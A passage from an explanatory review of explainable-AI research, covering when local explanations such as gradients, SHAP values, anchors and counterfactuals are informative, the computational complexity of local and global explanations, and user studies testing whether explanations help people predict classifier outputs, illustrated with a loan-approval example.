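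An explanation is non-trivial if it excludes at least one function, as this one does. If the lender had said that her income was enough regardless of her debt and history, the explanation would have been true but trivial, because it holds under all six rules.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it also makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Draw *n* random inputs *x*ᵢ, give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the best match:

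*R*ₙ(*F*) = E[max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ)].

With *n* = 1 and approval coded as +1, the six rules have a complexity of 1/2. For the four kinds of applicant without a steady income, some rule matches the label, whichever it is, which gives a value of 1. The other four kinds are always approved, so matches and mismatches average out to 0. The lender's explanation is informative because it settles the decision for applicant 000, which lowers the complexity to 3/8.

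In this example, each kind of applicant makes up an eighth of the population. But when features are continuous, any exact combination of values has probability zero, and several common kinds of explanation stop being informative. One is the anchor, a rule such as "applicants with an income above $40,000 and debt below $5,000 are approved". A perfect anchor is correct for every input it covers, and an imperfect one is correct for a stated share of them. A counterfactual explanation is an input that the classifier assigns to a different class from the input being explained.

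| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP values | trees of any depth | trees with a depth limit |
| Imperfect anchor | trees of any depth | trees with a depth limit |
| Perfect anchor | — | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees with a depth limit |
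| Nearest counterfactual | — | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The proof for gradients takes the function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the explained input until its slope there matches the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside this region, so the bent function fits their labels just as well. Even for near-linear functions, if tiny but steep wiggles around a straight line are allowed, the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle.

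SHAP is harder to fool because it depends on outputs far from the explained input. However, the usual version depends only on the overall average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input, which random continuous inputs almost never do. A deep enough tree can fit the labels with tiny leaves that avoid the shared values, and still have the required average. The same argument works for additive models whose curves are deep trees, although SHAP exactly recovers how far each curve's value at the explained input is from that curve's average.

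The table also shows two ways to make explanations informative. One is for the recipient to know that the classifier is simple, for example because the developer discloses a limit on its depth. (Chow's theorem likewise applies only if the rule is a threshold function.) The other is for the explanation to cover a region of inputs. A perfect anchor does this directly. The nearest counterfactual does it by guaranteeing that every closer input has the same class as the explained one, but practical algorithms usually search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. For gradients, Günther and colleagues propose adding a radius within which the slope changes only slowly, which makes gradients informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes.

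The definition of "informative" excludes some things a person would want to know. A rejected applicant may learn that the classifier would approve her with exactly $4,000 of debt and everything else unchanged. She can act on this counterfactual, but it isn't informative about a very flexible classifier because it reveals the decision at only one point. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the gradient describes a neighbourhood that may be arbitrarily small, while informativeness depends on inputs drawn from the whole population.

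Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation should only give information about a single decision. They reply that explanation methods are very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge formally if every explanation is considered in isolation. They add that practical methods examine how the classifier behaves on other inputs, so the resulting explanation must narrow down which classifier it could be. This is a good reason to study what explanations reveal about the whole classifier, but the counterfactual is still useful to the applicant.

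The definition is also generous, because it counts any drop in complexity, however small. A gradient is informative only if there is a finite limit on how fast the function's slopes can change, and any finite limit is enough. If the limit is zero, the function is linear, and one output and its gradient determine it completely. Günther and colleagues say they don't yet know which limits would make gradients useful in practice. They cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, so some trained models may be simple enough. The recipient of an explanation would still need to know that the model being explained is one of them.

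For that reason, they doubt that current local explanations are suitable for auditing or for meeting the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, unless developers supply more information.

Collecting more explanations may not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues say that a set of explanations is not informative if no single explanation in it is informative. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study a related problem where the provider may have manipulated the explanations. An auditor or a group of users pools decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

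### The cost of computing local and global explanations

Even if a useful explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the computing time for local and global versions of the same questions. One question is which sufficient set of features is smallest. A set is sufficient for one input if keeping those features at that input's values guarantees the same output, whatever the other features are. A set is globally sufficient if this is true for every input.

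The woman's income is sufficient for her approval under the lenient loan rule, while her high debt and short history are together sufficient for her rejection under the strict rule. Under either rule, the only globally sufficient set contains all three features, because each of them can change someone's decision. The globally sufficient set is therefore the same under both rules, even though they lead to different decisions for her.

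| Smallest sufficient set | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one input | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| For all inputs | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every known method for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, and computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. So the local question is easier for linear models, and the global question is easier for trees and neural networks.

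In a linear model, each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution to the output. To explain a single decision, a program can fix the features that most support it, one by one, until the remaining features can't reverse it. The global question requires finding out whether a feature can ever change the decision. Suppose three yes/no features are worth 2, 2 and 1 points. With a cut-off of 3, the one-point feature matters when the other two total exactly 2, which is possible. With a cut-off of 4, they would have to total exactly 3, which is impossible, so the feature never matters. With many features, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Bassan and colleagues use that problem to prove the global question is hard.

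For trees and networks, the global question is easier because there is only one minimal globally sufficient set. If two sets are globally sufficient, the features they share are also globally sufficient, because all the other features can be changed in two steps without affecting the output. The first step changes the features missing from one set, and the second changes the rest, which are missing from the other. A program can therefore start with all the features and discard unnecessary ones in any order, and it will always reach the same set.

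The local question can have many minimal answers. Under the lenient rule, applicant 111 would be approved on income alone, or on low debt and a long history together. A program that discards income first ends up with the larger set. In the worst case, the number of minimal sets for one input grows on the order of 2ⁿ/√*n* for *n* features, so finding the smallest can require a very long search. Checking each candidate set is quick for trees but coNP-complete for neural networks, which makes the local question even harder for networks. The global question needs only about one such check per feature, and Bassan and colleagues suggest running these checks with software that verifies properties of networks.

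Whether local or global explanations are easier to compute depends on the question. A feature is necessary for an input if changing it alone can change the output. In a neural network with yes/no features, a program can test this for one input by flipping the feature and running the network again, but testing whether the feature is necessary for every input is coNP-complete. Another question is what share of the possible values of the other features would leave the output unchanged when some features are held fixed. For each type of model, the local and global versions of this question are in the same complexity class.

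Bassan and colleagues also show that a feature belongs to the minimal globally sufficient set if and only if it is necessary for at least one input. Someone who knew which features were necessary for each input could therefore work out the global set, but the loan rules show that knowing the global set is not enough to work out which features are necessary for each input.

These results describe how hard the worst cases become as models grow, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. A lender with three yes/no features, for example, can check all eight kinds of applicant. The proofs use yes/no features, though Bassan and colleagues report that many of the results carry over to numerical ones. Even when explanations are hard to find, computing the output for one input is fast for all three types of model, so an analyst with access to the classifier can always run it on the woman's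 application.

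## Comparing truth, output and expectation when the classifier is wrong

An analyst who relies on belief projection expects the classifier to decide the woman's case as the analyst would. Three functions help separate the analyst's knowledge of lending from knowledge of the classifier. For an input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the true class, *g*(*x*) is the classifier's output, and *h*(*x*) is the output a person expects. Forward simulation measures how often *h* matches *g*.

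If the classifier is perfect, *f* and *g* are the same function. Anyone who knows the truth can then predict every output without knowing which features the classifier uses.

With two classes, the expectation matches the output in two situations:

| | Person expects the correct class | Person expects the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | match | no match |
| Classifier is wrong | no match | match |

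Knowing the truth is enough to predict the classifier's output only when the classifier is right. If a person's expectation matches the output when the classifier is wrong, the person may simply have made the same mistake.

### How the share of errors changes a simulation score

Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent accurate, and a person trying to predict its output always chooses the correct class. The person correctly predicts 90 per cent of the classifier's outputs overall, but none of its errors. On a sample where the classifier is wrong half the time, the person scores 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

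Most people know the truth only some of the time. Let *p* be the classifier's accuracy and *q* the accuracy of a person who answers with their own opinion of the correct class. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability *pq* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With two classes, two wrong answers are always the same, so the match rate is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

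With more classes, two wrong answers can differ, so the match rate is lower. If *p* and *q* are both 0.95, the formula gives a match rate of 0.905. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) concludes from this example that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that even if the two never made a mistake on the same input, they would agree on 90 per cent of inputs.

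The same formula works for any sample if *p* stands for the share of its inputs that the classifier gets right. The table compares two people who rely on their opinion of the truth with a third who knows something about the classifier and correctly predicts 80 per cent of its outputs, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

| Person | 10% errors | 50% errors | Only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
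| Always knows the truth and predicts it | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Knows the truth 80% of the time and predicts it | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Predicts 80% of outputs, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the ordinary sample, the person who knows nothing about the classifier gets the highest score. A simulation score therefore means little unless the researchers also report the share of errors in the sample. *ConSim* (2025), which uses a language model in place of the person, defines its score as the accuracy of the guesses on new samples. Such a score can still show which of two explanations helps more on the same inputs, but the possible gain may be small. If people already score 90 per cent by knowing the truth, a perfect explanation can add only 10 points.

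Knowing the true label helps least in predicting a classifier's output when the classifier is wrong on half of the inputs. If it were wrong on all of them, a person who learned this could predict every output by choosing the wrong label. *Evaluating Explainable AI* used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives to stop people from succeeding by guessing the true label. With this balance, always giving the true label or always giving the same answer scores 50 per cent.

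This balance doesn't help if a person and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes. A blurred photograph of a wolf may look like a dog to both. The person would then score above 50 per cent without knowing anything about the classifier, so researchers still need a baseline. A balanced sample also doesn't show how often people would predict the classifier's output correctly in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. If researchers report separate scores for correct outputs and errors, readers can calculate the score for any mixture of the two.

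Researchers who compare people with image classifiers use a different correction, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls error consistency. They subtract the match rate expected by chance from the observed one, and divide by the largest possible value of that difference:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The expected rate comes from the formula above, where *q* is the share of the person's answers that are correct. In the ordinary sample, both people who rely on the truth get a κ of 0, and the person who knows something about the classifier gets about 0.35.

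### The loan rules as truth and classifier

The lenient and strict loan rules show how little feature importances may reveal about errors. Suppose applicants repay only if they have a steady income and at least one other advantage, as the strict rule requires, but the lender's classifier uses the lenient rule.

The classifier is right about six of the eight kinds of applicant. It wrongly approves the woman, who has only a steady income, and applicant 011, who has everything except a steady income.

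A loan officer who knows who will repay, and expects the classifier to agree, predicts the same six decisions and misses both of the classifier's errors. Learning the feature importances doesn't help, because income, debt and history affect the classifier's decisions exactly as much as they affect repayment. The officer could reasonably take this match as a sign that the classifier works correctly.

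An officer who has used the importances to narrow the options to the lenient and strict rules could predict every decision with one more fact. The officer knows that the strict rule is the truth, so if the lender admits that the classifier makes mistakes, the classifier must be using the lenient rule.

Both errors are wrongful approvals, which shows why a test needs more than an equal number of correct outputs and errors. If a test included these two applicants and two correctly approved ones, someone who always answered "approve" would get a perfect score.

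### Knowing the truth, the output or the error

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) builds a general framework from similar functions. It calls *f* the task decision boundary and *g* the model decision boundary, using "boundary" for the whole function instead of just the border between classes. Its third function, model error, equals 1 if *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ and 0 otherwise. A person has their own, possibly wrong, version of each of the three functions. The expectation *h* is the person's version of *g*.

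With two classes, you can work out the truth, the output or whether the output is wrong if you know the other two. Knowing only one may not help with the others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a decision tree with two levels. People can easily predict its outputs, but if the task is hard for them, they may not be able to tell which outputs are wrong. The loan officer, by contrast, knows the truth but not the output.

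What people need to know depends on their role. Doctors mainly want to know the truth about a patient, while a rejected loan applicant may care more about how the classifier decides and whether it made a mistake she can appeal. Developers look for errors to fix.

Chen and colleagues examined 30 studies of explanations and found that every behavioural measure tested knowledge of at least one of the three functions. They count forward simulation and questions about which feature matters most as tests of knowledge of *g*, though they call the feature questions coarse.

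The framework also distinguishes emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as recognising objects in photographs, people know the truth, usually because human labels define it. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a hotel review is fake, people don't fully know the truth. Chen and colleagues treat these as the ends of a spectrum. Lending is closer to discovery, since a real loan officer doesn't know who will repay.

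In an emulation task, a person who sees the output immediately knows whether it is wrong. If the output is hidden, the person still knows the truth, so a high simulation score may show only that the classifier is accurate. In a discovery task, seeing the output doesn't reveal whether it is wrong.

### What an explanation adds to the output

Chen and colleagues used these distinctions to prove two theorems about explanations computed from the classifier alone. Theorem 1 states that such an explanation can improve a person's understanding of *g* when the output is hidden. Without the explanation, the person's prediction for an input doesn't depend on how this particular classifier treats that input. The explanation links the prediction to the classifier because it is computed from *g*.

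The theorem shows that an explanation can bring improvement, but not that every explanation does. Chen and colleagues consider the most a person could learn by processing all the available information rationally. Even someone who did this couldn't tell the two loan rules apart by their feature importances.

Theorem 2 states that when a person sees the output, an explanation computed from *g* alone can't improve their understanding of the truth or of model error unless they have some intuitions about the task. In an emulation task, the person already knows the truth and the output, so there is nothing left to learn about that input. In a discovery task, the explanation depends only on the input and the classifier, so it contains no separate evidence about the truth. A person without intuitions can then do no better than follow the classifier, so the two working together can't outperform both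 the person alone and the classifier alone.

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts texts by subject but knows no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the classifier associates this string with sports, but can't tell whether that association is correct.

A person with relevant knowledge can use an explanation to find errors, such as the classifier relying on something irrelevant or treating a relevant feature as evidence for the wrong class. But their intuitions can mislead them. In a dataset of real and fake reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake. Such a general word may be a useful clue, because people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood, even though using it seems like an obvious mistake.

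Theorem 2 also assumes, as Chen and colleagues state in a footnote, that the explanation can't contain information that would directly improve a bad output. This may be false for an overfitted classifier. Suppose a deep decision tree approves everyone who earns more than $40,000, except people who earn between $50,000 and $50,010, because one past borrower in that range defaulted. An explanation that listed the decisions for similar applicants would reveal the odd rejection. Someone with no knowledge of lending could reasonably overrule it, because similar cases usually belong to the same class. The lender could use the same reasoning to correct the tree automatically, so the assumption is in effect that developers have already made every such correction.

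Even if the assumption holds, an explanation may help people find errors. Chen and colleagues include confidence scores among the explanations in their survey. Suppose a classifier approves 100 applicants, 80 with 95 per cent confidence and 20 with 60 per cent, and these figures are accurate. About 4 of the first group and 8 of the second will default. For each applicant, the best guess is still that the classifier is right. But an officer with time to recheck 20 applications would find about 8 of the 12 errors by choosing the low-confidence ones, compared with 2 or 3 by choosing at random. Theorem 2 is therefore convincing as a claim about the best guess for each applicant, but Chen and colleagues state it as a claim about the correlation between actual errors and the person's judgments. Choosing the low-confidence applications would raise that correlation even if the officer knew nothing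 about lending.

Researchers can also measure what an explanation adds. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much a perfectly rational agent's expected score would rise if the agent saw the explanation as well as a person's decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) introduces an explanation that shows how each feature affects the useful information a prediction adds to human judgment. People and the classifier performed better together with both this explanation and a standard SHAP explanation than with SHAP alone or no explanation. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the new explanation uses information about human decisions as well as the classifier.

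Chen and colleagues recommend including information about the truth or about errors in explanations, such as the fact that the classifier is 90 per cent accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. In the loan example, the lender does something similar by admitting that the classifier makes mistakes.

### From single cases to the whole classifier

The two theorems concern one input at a time, but Chen and colleagues note that the real goal is often global understanding, which they discuss in an appendix. When a person sees many cases, each can change their intuitions, which then affect how they judge the next. A developer who knows the correct subject of every text learns little from one misclassified text, but a series of them may show how far a bug extends. In discovery tasks, seeing outputs can improve a person's view of *g*, but if they have no intuitions about the task, what the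 classifier has learned limits what they can learn about the truth.

The appendix uses "global understanding" in two senses. In the formal framework, it means the person's version of an entire function, which would give an answer for every input. But in discussing topic classification, Chen and colleagues describe global understanding of the classifier as knowing which features are important, and add that LIME explanations can improve this "and thus also model error". Knowing the important features does help if the classifier relies on one unrelated to the subject, because the developer can expect errors wherever that feature is misleading. But the loan officer knows the truth and the exact importances, and still can't tell which applicants the classifier gets wrong.

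### An experiment on agreement with a classifier

Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition by asking 242 American adults to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, each with an output and an explanation that highlighted one feature. The researchers invented the outputs and explanations so they could control how well these fitted common intuitions.

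A group of 136 participants saw each person's education and age. The other 106 saw two numbers labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Every profile described either someone in their twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties who had only finished middle school.

The main analysis covers the 70 participants in the first group who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. When the output matched the person's education and the explanation highlighted education, they agreed with 90.71 per cent of outputs. When the explanation for the same output highlighted age instead, agreement fell to 83.57 per cent. These explanations violated both intuitions, for example by giving a person's youth as the reason for a high income.

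Most of the difference came from the young people with master's degrees. The number of participants who agreed that these people had a high income fell from 60 to 52 of the 70. For the older, less educated people, the number who agreed with the low-income output fell only from 67 to 65.

The output affected participants' agreement far more than the explanation did. When the output contradicted the person's education, agreement was 25 per cent if the explanation highlighted age and 22.14 per cent if it highlighted education. Participants seem to have relied mainly on their own opinion of the person's income. They always saw the output before answering, so the experiment didn't test whether they could predict it. Since the outputs were invented, agreement doesn't measure whether participants could find a real classifier's mistakes.

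Chen and colleagues also report that people followed the classifier more often when the features had no names. Average agreement was 70.64 per cent with anonymous features and 54.32 per cent with named ones. But the agreement rates for anonymous features in an appendix table average only about 45 per cent, which would reverse the result. The May 2023 version of the paper, which was published that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, still contains both figures.

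The table probably reports standard deviations instead of the percentages of participants who agreed. Its first entry is 40.75 per cent, but no whole number of people out of 106 gives that percentage. If 84 of the 106 participants agreed with an output, the standard deviation of their answers (1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement) would be 0.4075. All eight entries match standard deviations in this way, and the corresponding numbers of people add up to 599 agreements out of 848 answers, or 70.64 per cent.

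These reconstructed numbers also suggest that hiding the names didn't remove every intuition. Participants in the anonymous group agreed with about 78 per cent of outputs when the highlighted number and the predicted income were both high or both low, but with only about 64 per cent when one was high and the other low.

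## Experiments comparing knowledge of features with prediction of outputs

Some researchers, unlike Chen and colleagues, have hidden the classifier's output and asked participants to predict it, a task called forward simulation. Others have asked participants which features a classifier uses. When the same participants do both tasks, researchers can test directly whether knowing the features helps people predict the decisions.

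### Naming the features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. The training set had 20 photographs, in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told huskies from wolves, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell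 from 10 to 3.

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the rise. The students also never predicted an output. They probably could have, because this classifier relies on a single feature, and anyone who knows that snow leads to "wolf" knows the full rule. So the experiment can't show whether naming features is enough to predict outputs when a classifier combines several features.

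In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used a classifier with more than one relevant feature. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Peeky's legs were closer to the middle of its body than Stretchy's. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, colour helped distinguish the animals, because Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. The shape of the blocks also differed between the animals, but only when the position of the legs was already enough to identify them. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

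A neural network learned to distinguish the animals with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The researchers changed one attribute of a picture at a time and measured how often each change flipped the network's output. They also fitted a straight line to the changes in the network's score. The R² of that line is close to 1 if changing an attribute moves the score in a consistent direction, and close to 0 if the direction is random.

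| Attribute changed | Outputs that flip | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Posture: rotation | 3.5% | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

The researchers analysed data from 192 of the main study's 240 participants. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, pictures altered step by step to move the network's score towards the other animal. A third saw "concepts", rows of pictures with highlighted regions that shared a pattern in the network's internal activity. Everyone then rated five attributes (legs, colour, background, posture and shape) as relevant or irrelevant to the network.

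Participants with the grid of sorted examples rated features correctly 80.8 per cent of the time, and those with counterfactuals 84.5 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Those with concepts were correct 32.2 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Counterfactuals helped with colour, which 82.3 per cent of that group rated correctly, compared with 59.2 per cent of the grid group. But they made people worse at judging the background, because the altered pictures also changed it very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that it mattered.

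The participants' written answers show one reason why they missed that colour was relevant. Many assumed that a feature that matters overall must determine the class in every picture. One participant noticed blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour couldn't be relevant. Most of the people who reasoned this way got colour wrong.

Participants in this experiment did not predict outputs, and a perfect score on the feature ratings would not have guaranteed good predictions. The correct rating for the background was "irrelevant", although changing it flipped about one output in 38. Bending the animal was also counted as irrelevant, but it flipped outputs almost as often as changing the shape of the animal's blocks.

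### Noticing features and predicting outputs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked the same people to name features and to predict outputs. Their classifier was a neural network that recognised 20 kinds of object in photographs. They did not train it to the best possible performance because they wanted to see whether participants could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

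The 64 participants, who all had a technical background, each worked through 14 photographs, seven for the class "cat" and seven for the class "horse". For each one, they first saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it wasn't there. Participants then listed two or three features they thought the network used and predicted whether it would report the animal in the new photograph. Half of them also saw a saliency map next to each of the 12 examples, but nobody saw one for the new photograph.

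The maps affected which features participants noticed much more than how well they predicted the network's outputs. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, made up 83.9 per cent of those named by participants who saw the maps, compared with 54.6 per cent among the others. Participants who saw the maps made 60.7 per cent of their predictions correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent among the others (p = 0.045), or about 8.5 instead of 7.7 of the 14 photographs. Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

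The researchers counted the kinds of feature people named, but didn't check whether the network used each one. The maps may even have drawn attention away from properties they can't highlight, such as contrast or lighting.

Across all participants, the predictions were far better when the network was right:

| What the network did | Photographs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported the animal | 6 | 79.4% |
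| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 46.9% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 4 | 36.7% |

The network was right about only 42.9 per cent of these photographs, but participants expected it to be right 67.3 per cent of the time. Belief projection would produce this overestimate, since participants could see for themselves whether there was an animal.

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for accuracy on the network's errors, 49.2 per cent for false reports and 43.8 per cent for missed animals. These may describe only the participants who saw maps, since the figures in the table match the average of both groups. If so, the maps made almost no difference when the network was right, and nearly all the improvement was on photographs it got wrong. Accuracy on missed animals would have risen from about 30 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However,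 Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about types of outcome, because they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

The researchers also explain why noticing a feature may not help much with prediction. To apply what a map shows, a participant has to recognise the feature in a new photograph, at a different size and angle, then guess how much it adds to the score and how it interacts with other features. Someone who knows that the network uses a cat's nose still doesn't know whether hiding the nose would lower the score by 0.1 or by 0.6. In pilot studies, people found the output almost impossible to predict when the score was close to the cut-off and easy to predict when the score was high, so the researchers chose photographs with scores in between.

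### When saliency maps improve prediction

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger gains on some tasks and none on another. They collected data from 1,150 people online, 723 of whom passed their checks. Each participant worked on one of three tasks. Participants saw one of six kinds of saliency map, no map, or a control map that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The new images had no maps, but participants could look back at the images they had studied.

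The researchers measured how useful a kind of map was by comparing people who had studied it with people who had studied no explanations:

usefulness = P(correct prediction after studying maps) / P(correct prediction after studying no maps).

One task repeated the husky and wolf problem with a classifier that relied on the background. Half the outputs were wrong, so identifying the animal did not help predict the output. Another task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, classified by ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Half of these outputs were also wrong.

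The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for three of the six kinds of map. Grad-CAM highlights broad areas using the last image-processing layer of the network. A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Task | No map | Control map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
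| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 60.0% |

On the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted about 21 percentage points more outputs correctly than people without maps. This partly fills a gap in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, because people used what they knew about the background to predict outputs correctly. On the leaves task, the gain was smaller but still significant for SmoothGrad, the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On the foxes task, no kind of map significantly improved predictions.

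Colin and colleagues think that maps fail on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responds to pointed ears or wide ones. Similarly, an applicant can't learn from an importance score for debt how much debt is too much. To test their explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps tended to be less useful when these regions were more similar, and on the foxes the regions were similar for every kind of map. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways, such as the network they use.

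Poor maps are a less likely explanation. Researchers often judge a map by its faithfulness, for example by deleting the pixels it highlights and checking how far the classifier's score falls. Colin and colleagues found no pattern in the faithfulness scores that would explain the failure on the foxes. On the other two tasks, some of the most faithful maps were among the least useful.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, also used ResNet50 and ImageNet. Their results cover 166 people, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology, who saw saliency maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation (a method that mostly highlights edges). In each of 12 trials, participants saw three images from one class with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of images in that class the network classifies correctly, and predicted which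 of six further images it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods for estimating accuracy, but for judging single images it was significantly better only than LIME. The differences were small, and no group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the maps helped. If the network classified 70 per cent of the images correctly, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time and beaten all three groups.

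Kares and colleagues also asked participants which features they thought the network used. In a footnote, they report that people with Guided Backpropagation named more features than people with LIME. The Guided Backpropagation group did not, however, judge single images significantly better. The researchers left this comparison out of their main results because naming more features need not mean understanding more, and because it is hard to tell which of the named features are relevant.

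### Word weights and the direction of an effect

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed participants 16 examples with explanations, then removed the explanations and asked them to predict the model's outputs on new examples. For a text classifier, none of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved the predictions. Participants said they had trouble remembering during the test what they had learned before it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) wanted to improve on this experiment. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, they distinguished between being able to predict an output and being able to push it in a chosen direction.

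Arora and colleagues therefore gave participants one test example after every two training examples. Their classifiers labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People judge only about 60 per cent of such reviews correctly, so a participant's own opinion is a poor guide to a classifier's output. One classifier was a linear model with a weight for each word, and it labelled about 87.8 per cent of reviews correctly.

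Participants first predicted the classifier's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident in its output, without changing what the review said about the hotel. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but couldn't add a claim that a waiter was rude. They saw how the classifier responded to each edit. One group also saw words highlighted according to their weights, but only during training.

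| Result in the test, linear model | No weights in training | Weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Average reduction in confidence | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Reviews with a flipped output | 15.0% | 16.0% |

People who had seen the weights were hardly better at predicting outputs than people who hadn't, but their edits lowered the classifier's confidence about one and a half times as much. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations without understanding how all the words combine. This makes sense for a linear model, because if you know that "my family" counts towards "fake", you can remove it and lower the total without knowing whether the total is above or below the cut-off. Similarly, the loan analyst can tell the woman that paying off her debts won't hurt, but not whether she will be approved.

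The other classifier was BERT, a neural network for language. Local explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help participants lower its confidence. Global information did help. It consisted of the word weights of a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, together with a list of that model's strongest words. But for BERT, too, no method clearly improved participants' predictions.

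### Giving people the full rule

In all of these experiments, participants had to work out the classifier's behaviour from examples or partial descriptions. Slack and colleagues instead gave people the complete model and asked them to calculate its output. They recruited 1,000 participants and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden units. The inputs were numbers labelled only with letters, so participants couldn't use outside knowledge to guess the output. The tree was shown as a flow chart, and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum. After finding the output for one input, participants had to give the output for a slightly changed input. They could see their earlier calculations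 but had no blanks to fill in for the new ones.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

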